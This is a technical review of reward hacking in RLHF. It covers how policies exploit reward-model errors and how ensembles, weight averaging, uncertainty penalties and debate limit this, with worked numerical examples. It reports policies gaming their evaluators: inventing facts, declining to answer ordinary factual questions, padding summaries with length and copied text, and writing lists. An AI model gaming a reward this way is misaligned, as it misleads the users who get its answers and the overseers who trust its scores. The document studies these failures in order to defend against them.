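# Reward model ensembles and adversarially trained reward models as partial analogues of debate

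## Reward models, their exploits and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the *policy*, to give responses that people prefer. A training run produces far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so people compare a limited number of responses and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is used to train the policy. Some developers instead use a *judge*, an ordinary language model with written instructions to assess the response. The term *evaluator* covers both reward models and judges.

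Evaluators make mistakes, and because the policy receives only the score, training reinforces a response that scores well by mistake as strongly as one that deserves its score. Three defences add a second evaluator. Developers can combine the scores of several reward models (an *ensemble*), retrain a reward model on bad responses that an adversary has found, or hold a *debate*, in which an opponent argues against the response before a judge decides.

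### How a reward model learns

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out a procedure that has since become standard. Labellers saw pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy to raise the reward model's output.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is then

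P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident errors produce the largest corrections.

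Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. This is harmless for a single reward model but makes the scores of several hard to compare. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Its reward models, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, gave the human-preferred summary the higher score in 66% to 71% of held-out pairs. Part of the shortfall is noise in the labels, since human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The rest is error in the reward model, and the loss does not constrain the score at all on responses unlike those in the training pairs.

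### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In *best-of-n* sampling the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the responses that now come out, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

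KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 256 this gives 5.545 − 0.996, or about 4.5 nats. The distance grows with the logarithm of n, so increasing it much further takes many more samples. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500 and reached only about 8.4 nats.

The formula is an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, though many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, a condition that generally holds for long free-form text and fails for short answers.

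Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The policy π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable in many small steps. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from its starting point π₀, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance and maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π from π₀).

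The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(x, y)/β). If a reward model overrates one response by δ, the optimised policy therefore multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by e^(δ/β). With β = 0.5, an error of one point multiplies those odds by about seven, and a smaller β makes the factor much larger.

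### Exploits

A response's *true quality* is how good it is by the standard that the evaluator stands in for. An *exploit* is a kind of response that an evaluator scores highly although its true quality is low. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests for exploits by comparing a reward model with a trusted reference. An attack succeeds if it produces two responses to the same prompt that the reward model and the reference rank in opposite orders. Near-ties can pass this test by chance, so the paper also uses a stricter one, in which the bad response must score above the average for ordinary responses while the reference places it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. The paper reports several exploits in large, highly ranked reward models, including responses with no punctuation and responses with random text in the middle.

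Exploits that arise in ordinary training tend to look more like legitimate answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two reward models, one built on the Qwen family of open models and the other on Llama, and then asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The Qwen reward model scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% or 95% before training, depending on the policy. The Llama reward model instead gave high scores to telling the user how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Both reward models were trained on the same pool of preference pairs and were equally accurate on held-out pairs.

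*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. This suggests that better design can't avoid exploits altogether. But the theorem only covers what is possible somewhere among all policies, so how soon a given training run arrives at a harmful one has to be measured.

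### The overoptimization curve

Measuring the harm directly would mean asking people to rate responses at every stage of optimisation, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true quality, a design later researchers have copied many times. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use to train it.

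The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and fell. This is *overoptimization*, or *reward hacking*: optimising an evaluator's score past the point where true quality stops rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed R(d) = d(α − β log d). Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. Roughly, α measures how fast optimisation pays at the start and β how fast the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero, no better than the untouched policy, at twice that d. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held.

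Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to errors that appear when optimisation pushes responses outside the range the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training pairs, so the reward model goes on favouring length well past the point where it helps. They looked beyond random noise because well-behaved noise would only make true quality rise more slowly than the score, never drop. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise of this kind, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise, in proportion to its share of the variance. If quality and noise varied equally, half of every gain in score would be a gain in quality.

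Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score. A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) started out better but overoptimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not improve the curve, though the experimenters warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

Work in 2026 has revised parts of this picture. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 41% to 66% of the final gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in gold score, yet the gold score levelled off and hardly fell. They credit the KL penalty, and the gold score did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. This fits the 2022 finding reasonably well, since a penalty that stops a policy early would leave it near the top of the curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri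 and Farias (2026) repeated the gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured how much extra preference data helps. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest attainable gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that law, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4. More data of the same kind therefore raises the peak very slowly, which is a good reason to try adding a second evaluator.

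Because the gold model is itself a reward model, it may share errors with the smaller ones. The policy can then exploit a shared error without the gold score showing it, a weakness that matters a good deal for that search. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not carry over to real human preferences.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different problem, which is that some answers are too hard for a person to judge unaided. It proposes a zero-sum game in which two players each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as something to test. For example, suppose the question is where to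 spend a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and if the debate ended there, the judge would choose wrongly. Bob then answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The shortest version of debate has two moves, an answer and an objection. Without an opponent, a policy succeeds if there *exists* a response that the evaluator accepts, and any exploit meets that condition. With an opponent, the policy needs a response that the evaluator still accepts after *every* objection the opponent could raise. An exploit now fails if some objection exposes it, provided that the opponent finds that objection and the evaluator gives it due weight.

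Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this version to train a language model at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI model.) The *proposer* answers a mathematics question, and the *critic* writes an objection to the answer. A weaker language model, the judge, reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single policy plays both roles under different prompts, so training in either role updates the same weights.

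The judge's weights stay frozen while the policy trains. Irving and colleagues had also kept the judge fixed in their one experiment, a game about images of handwritten digits, because training it alongside the players would require knowing the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, with the liar committed to one false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The judge was the same network in both cases, so the gain came entirely from which pixels it saw.

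The players' rewards, r and 1 − r, have a fixed total, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Irving and colleagues pointed out that rewarding both players for honesty would require defining honesty in advance, which nobody can do, and would let the players collude on a consistent pair of lies. However, under opposed rewards the critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one, so both players can exploit a frozen judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with the judge alone, but they had to cap the length of the critiques to achieve this.

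Debate is also closer to reward modelling than it looks. Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues expected a learned reward predictor to judge most debates instead of a person. The judge would then be a reward model whose input includes an objection.

How much a second evaluator adds seems to depend on whether it makes the same errors as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues give two examples from reward models for a helpful assistant. In one, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and combining it with others reduced the error. In the other, every reward model in the ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user. A critic could tell the judge that the second reply never answers the question if it recognised the fault, but critics do not always notice more than judges do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*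 (2026) reports gains on three of five pairings of tasks and models, and none where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

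## Combining several reward models: the rules and what they gain

The easiest way to add a second evaluator is to train the first one again. A developer trains several copies of a reward model on the same preferences, changing little more than the random seed, and combines their scores into one number for the policy to maximise. These copies, the *members* of the ensemble, learn much the same thing from the training pairs, but their scores can differ on unfamiliar responses, so an exploit that works on one member may fail on the others. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the scores and, even more, on how the members differ.

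### Three rules

Suppose an ensemble has k members, and member i gives response y to prompt x the score r_i(x, y). Coste and colleagues compared three rules. The *mean* is

R = m = (1/k) Σ r_i(x, y).

*Worst-case optimisation* takes the lowest score,

R = min r_i(x, y),

and *uncertainty-weighted optimisation* takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for *disagreement*, the spread of the members' scores on that response:

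R = m − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i(x, y) − m)².

The sum divided by k is the variance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead, which makes the penalty proportional to the gap between scores rather than to its square.

Taking the mean reduces an error but doesn't remove it. If one of five members overrates a response by five points, the response still gains one point. If the ensemble uses the minimum score instead, the response gains nothing as long as one member scores it correctly, and there is no weight to tune. But a good response then gets a low score if even one member underrates it.

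### A shared zero point

Both the minimum and the penalty compare scores across members, but the usual training loss stays the same if all of one member's scores for a prompt shift by a constant.

Suppose one member of a five-model ensemble, member 1, adds 10 to all its scores for some prompt and the others add nothing. Under the mean, every response gains two points and the ranking stays the same. Under the minimum, the ensemble in effect loses a member, because member 1's scores are now too high ever to be the lowest. Under the variance penalty, every response has a large spread, and each point by which member 1 rates a response above the ensemble's average, leaving out the added 10, adds another 4 to the variance. The policy would therefore be penalized for responses that member 1 rates highly, even where member 1 is right.

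Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with the extra term mentioned earlier. For a pair in which people chose y⁺ over y⁻, it adds to the loss

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

with η = 0.01. If a member scores the two responses 7 and 5, the sum is 12 and the term comes to 1.44. Scores of 1 and −1 keep the same lead of two points and add nothing. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "consistent with the source" or "not consistent", don't need the term, because the labels already fix the zero.

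### A worked example

The table shows the scores that three members give to three responses to one prompt. A is a good response, B is a bad one that exploits an error in member 1, and C is a bad one that exploits an error in all three. The last column uses the variance with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
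| B (exploits one member) | 3.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C (exploits all three) | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, because member 1's mistake is large enough to outweigh two low scores. The minimum and the penalty both pick A. If C is added, all three rules pick C. Only one member makes the error on B, so that error is *member-specific*. The error on C is a *shared error*. Because the members agree about C, a measure of disagreement cannot detect the error, and the penalty on C is 0.003, the same as on the good response.

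Caution can also penalize a good response. Suppose a fourth response is better than A, but one member underrates it, so its scores are 2.5, 2.4 and 0.5. Its minimum is 0.5, so A wins under that rule. Its mean minus the penalty is 1.38, so it beats A, but it still loses 0.42 points because one member underrated it. An outlying score raises the variance equally whether it is too high or too low.

### Gains against a gold reward model

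Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in most experiments each reward model in the ensemble had 44 million.

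With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% above the average single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% above it when they were noisy, although the abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. The minimum and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean overoptimized on noisy labels.

Percentage gains in a reward model's score depend on where its zero point is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen response beat the single reward model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used, which is a modest edge for a 75% gain in score. When the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was higher, at 72% for the mean and 74% for the penalty.

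Combining reward models helps partly because it protects against an unlucky random seed. Some of the five single reward models led to severe overoptimization and others did not, and their loss on held-out pairs did not predict which would. The model with the highest loss was among those that did not. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore has no easy way to tell whether it will lead to severe overoptimization.

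Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty. With an ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed 0.2, which hurt the gold score. In the ideal solution given earlier, an error of one point multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 150 at β = 0.2 and e^100 at β = 0.01, so the smaller penalty alone could hardly have held the policy back. Runs that continued to 10,000 steps, more than three times the usual length, stayed close to their best gold score.

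The members' disagreement during training suggests why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when the objective also included a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses like B. The exact weight had little effect on results, which fits the example, where a weight of 0.1 is already enough to score B (0.96) below A (1.00). The number of members mattered more. A fourth member improved results noticeably, and a fifth added little.

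One sample prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. Policies trained with the minimum and with the penalty wrote readable answers, but one placed the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. The ensemble removed the repetition but not the invented facts, which reward models of 44 million parameters probably can't detect, even if more of them are combined.

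### Gains on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues asked where the differences between ensemble members should come from. They used three tasks, two of which had real human preferences as training data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a *finetune ensemble* combines five from the same pretraining run.

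On held-out pairs from the two preference tasks, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. They disagreed more on the responses that optimisation selects. For the largest summarisation models, best-of-64 sampling raised the selecting model's average score for the summaries from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summaries 2.63 on average, and those from different runs gave them 2.35. About a ninth of the apparent gain therefore disappears when a model from the same pretraining run rescores the summaries, and about a quarter disappears when a separately pretrained model does. Some errors evidently come from pretraining and remain after fine-tuning again with a new seed.

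The win rates follow the same order. The win rate is how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original policy. With the largest members, best-of-64 sampling and the mean rule, the pretrain ensemble won 90% of the time, the finetune ensemble 87.3% and the average single reward model 85.3%. On the dialogue task, with best-of-32, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

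The choice of rule mattered less than the type of ensemble. In the summarisation test, the pretrain ensemble won 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with a standard-deviation penalty, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. Even the worst of these beat the best finetune ensemble. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest members, where the penalty reached 73.1% and the mean 72.1%. This fits reasonably well with the earlier experiment, where caution helped most when small members had learned from noisy labels. Cautious rules mostly discard information when the members are more accurate.

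The larger T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a prompted judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Single reward models were again significantly worse on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on summarisation but not on dialogue.

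Reinforcement learning moves the policy further and widens the differences. In summarisation with 770-million-parameter members and the weakest KL penalty, the larger evaluator's average score was 1.43 for a policy trained on a single reward model, 1.56 for a finetune ensemble and 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble. With 220-million-parameter members, the pretrain ensemble still did best, but loosening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered its score from −0.37 to −0.82. Some exploits worked against every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake.

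### Cheaper variants

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory of a single one and five times the computation to score each response. Pretraining each member separately takes far more computation still. Several methods try to keep the benefit of an ensemble with less memory and computation.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the reward models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, and then average each weight across the M models to get a single model. Scoring a response then takes the same compute as with one reward model. Averaging the weights of two arbitrary neural networks would normally produce a useless model. It works here because models that share their pretraining stay close enough in weight space that the models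 between them are also good.

The paper uses a simplified model to explain how averaging weights differs from averaging scores, which is what an ordinary ensemble does. Suppose each fine-tuning run has probability p of learning a given feature of the responses. The feature's influence is proportional to p when scores are averaged but to p² when weights are averaged, because it has to be present both in the part of the network that detects it and in the layer that turns it into a score. With averaged weights, a feature that nine runs in ten learn therefore outweighs one that two in ten learn by about 20 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 with averaged scores. Averaging weights thus reduces the influence of quirks of single runs, including wrong labels that a run has memorised.

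In summarisation, a policy trained on a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single one. The same AI labeller that had supplied the training preferences judged these comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed the eventual collapse further but did not raise peak performance. The experiments included only one ordinary ensemble, which had two members, so they don't show how weight averaging compares with the usual five-member ensemble.

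Weight averaging also gives up the disagreement that an ensemble can penalise, because a single set of weights produces a single score. And the members have to share their pretraining, which rules out the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on the length of a summary, the average probably will too. By the p² argument, averaging does not weaken a feature that every run learns.

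In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep a separate score for each member but let the members share most of their weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Five such corrections on one frozen model make an ensemble of five. Training updates only 1.25% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.53% in a 350-million-parameter model.

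Members that share so much tend to agree too readily. The researchers therefore stack the five A matrices and add a loss term that rewards a high *nuclear norm*, a proxy for the number of independent directions in the stack. Five identical matrices would have no more independent directions than one. Without this term, disagreement rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, so it barely distinguished the policy's good phase from its overoptimized one. With the term, disagreement kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. A policy that maximised the mean of the diverse ensemble still clearly overoptimized in summarisation, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented the overoptimization. The researchers warn that this penalty may also discourage good but unusual responses.

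An uncertainty penalty can also be computed without an ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the internal features that a frozen reward model computes on ordinary responses from the policy. The small network predicts badly on responses unlike those, and the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by reward model alone gave 71.5% correct, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from. Choosing from 512 answers with the penalty gave 81.1%.

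This penalty measures how unusual a response is, so it could in principle catch response C, on which every member of an ensemble agrees, if C looks unlike the policy's ordinary output. It would miss an exploit that the policy already produces often. The results on harder problems also suggest that the penalty can work better without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model alone ended at 1.7% correct, the combination at 11.0%, and the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, at 22.1%. In the paper's main illustration, the reward model gives its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignores the required format. A check for typical format would catch that answer without estimating quality.

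### One formula behind the three rules

The original rules were heuristics, and nothing in them determined the weight λ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. The paper is purely theoretical. It treats the score of a response as uncertain, with the members' scores as equally likely values, and imagines an adversary who may shift probability towards the low ones. The adversary pays τ times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the equal ones. When the adversary has done its worst, the response is left with a score of

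R = −τ · log[(1/k) Σ e^(−r_i/τ)].

As τ grows very large, the adversary does best to leave the probabilities almost unchanged, and R approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and R approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

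For response B with τ = 1, the adversary cuts the probability of member 1's score from 33% to 2%, and B ends up with 0.53, below A, which keeps 0.997. For C, no choice of τ brings the score below 1.9, because the adversary can only redistribute probability among scores the members have already given.

Pessimism is a choice, as the paper also derives a second formula from Bayesian inference that differs only in two signs and raises a response's score when uncertainty is higher. At τ = 1, this formula would give B 2.19 and put it ahead of C. The argument for pessimism is that optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the members overrate, so high scores on which they disagree deserve less trust than if their errors were only random.

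By default, Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient β, which leaves no weight to tune. But Coste and colleagues had their best results with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. For that β, the default would set λ to 50, which would lower B to about −102. The theory allows τ to be any multiple of β, and a multiple of 100 reproduces the experimental setting, but choosing the multiple amounts to tuning the weight.

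The derivation is more useful for showing where the variance penalty fails. B's scores are far from normally distributed, and any λ above about 0.52 takes its penalised score below 0.1, the lowest score that any member gave. No belief about which member is right could justify a score that low. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members' scores drawn from a normal distribution, the typical relative error of the estimate is √(2/4), or 71%, and reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. The paper still recommends the variance penalty for small ensembles, on the grounds that finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

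### Caution before reinforcement learning

All these rules apply caution while the policy is being optimised. Developers can also apply it earlier, by keeping the policy close to its starting point during a first round of training on fixed preference data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used three values of β, DPO's coefficient for keeping the policy close to the original, and then trained each resulting policy further on GSM8K problems against the mean score of three small reward models.

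Their measure of damage is the total amount by which the reward models' score exceeded the policy's accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. It rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Disagreement among the three reward models rose too, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This evidence is thin because it comes from only three settings in one model family, with no repeated runs to show how much the damage varies by chance. The measure looks unstable, since at the lowest β the gap fell as low as minus three million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero. The KL penalty in the second stage also changed with β, so the three runs differed in more than their first round of training.

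The evidence also doesn't support the proposed explanation, that a high β makes the policy's output less varied and so pushes its responses away from the reward models' training data. Variety was almost identical across the three policies, and the most conservative one produced responses closer to that data. The paper's proof shows variety increasing with β, the reverse of the claim it is meant to support. The result may still be real, and it would matter to anyone relying on a cautious first stage to protect a later one. It has little bearing on the rules for combining scores, because all three policies maximised a plain mean, with no penalty for disagreement.

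## Errors that all the reward models share

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates a response, no rule for combining their scores can reject it. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for exploits of such shared errors by comparing their trained policies' responses with the human preference data, and identified five large changes that had appeared during reinforcement learning. Training on an ensemble prevented none of them, even though its five members came from separate pretraining runs.

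### Five exploits that survived

The policy trained as a helpful assistant learned to write lists, though the preference labels did not clearly favour them. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After training, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used individually.

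Training doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts. It also doubled how much they copied, measured as the longest sequence of characters, allowing for gaps, that a summary shared with its post. The people who labeled the data had slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, but training increased both length and copying far beyond anything in the data.

The other two exploits appeared in a narrower task, writing news summaries that contain nothing the article doesn't support. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so the reward models may well have scored these summaries correctly for consistency with the article. Their training labels covered only consistency, so adding more members trained on the same labels would not make the ensemble reward usefulness. Ensembles brought only small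 gains on this task, and it made little difference whether the members shared their pretraining. The researchers suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy.

Win rates from the study's prompted judge, PaLM 2, give some indication of how much quality suffered, which counts of lists and characters don't measure. The trained policies' win rate under this judge fell as they moved further from their starting point. The larger T5 evaluator, trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, showed less of this decline.

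Eisenstein and colleagues argue that some exploits survive because reinforcement learning can push the policy far from the reward models' training data, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty in those regions, although they tend to estimate it well for responses close to the line between better and worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three members learn from pairs in which slightly longer summaries are better, and that they add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 50 extra characters. The first 50 extra characters are actually worth one point, and any more are worth nothing. For a summary with 50 extra characters, the mean score is correct. For one with 300, the members give 5.4, 6.0 and 6.6, so the mean is five points too high. The members disagree more than before, but their standard deviation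 is still only 0.49. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would remove only 0.12 points of the five-point error.

On the Reddit task, pairs of reward models agreed less over time about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Despite this, the models still agreed that longer summaries were better, and the summaries grew longer during training.

### Splitting the error in two

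Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error averaging can remove. Write J for the number of members (k in the earlier formulas). The score that member j gives to response y is

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y),

where q is true quality, b_j is the member's constant for the prompt, which leaves the ranking under the mean unchanged, and e_j is the remaining error. In the simplest case this error has two parts,

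e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the shared error and u_j is the member-specific error. Both vary from response to response, average zero and are independent of each other. Taking the mean of J members then leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

More members shrink the second term and leave the first as it was.

The same result can be written in terms of correlation. Let σ² be the variance of one member's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of two members, which in this simple case is the shared fraction, Var(c)/σ². The variance of the mean's error is

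σ² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ).

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the *effective number of members*,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

An ensemble's effective size is the number of reward models with independent errors that would give an equally accurate mean. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to calculate how much information a sample provides when the people in it resemble one another.

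With five members and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of members, J_eff, is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation an ensemble of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent members.

| Correlation ρ | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

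The typical size of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of members. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce it by 23% compared with one, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%. Lowering the correlation helps much more than adding members. For example, three members at ρ = 0.1 reduce the error more than any number at ρ = 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number for four reward models, two built on the small DeBERTa language model, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The effective number was 1.56 on responses from one small policy and 1.49 on responses from another. These values imply an average correlation of about 0.52 to 0.56, so adding more equally correlated models could not raise the effective number above about 1.9. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective number of only 1.09 to 1.16.

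These values may be too low. Nobody knew the true quality of the responses, so the researchers used the score of another reward model, from the Llama family, as a reference. If the reference overrates a response by one point, all four members appear to underrate it by one point. Noise in the reference therefore looks like an error that all the members share. Suppose the members' errors have variance 1 and a true correlation of 0.3, so that the four members are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. Noise with variance 0.5 in the reference would raise the apparent correlation to 0.53 and lower the apparent effective number to 1.5.

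The calculation assumes that the reference's errors are independent of the members' errors. If the reference is vulnerable to the same exploits as the members, the calculation instead underestimates their shared error, because subtracting the reference's score hides it. A second reference with independent errors would let researchers separate the references' noise from the members' shared error, and Afrin and Shihab show in a simulation that this correction works. It is harder to apply to real reward models. When they compared two references from different model families, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the references must have been a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models.

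### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement depends only on the member-specific part. When the members add the same constant for each prompt, the expected variance of their scores on one response is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

and c does not appear in it. Take five members whose shared and member-specific errors both have variance 0.5. Their expected disagreement is 0.4, and the variance of the mean's error is 0.6. If the variance of the shared error triples to 1.5, the variance of the mean's error rises to 1.6, but disagreement stays at 0.4.

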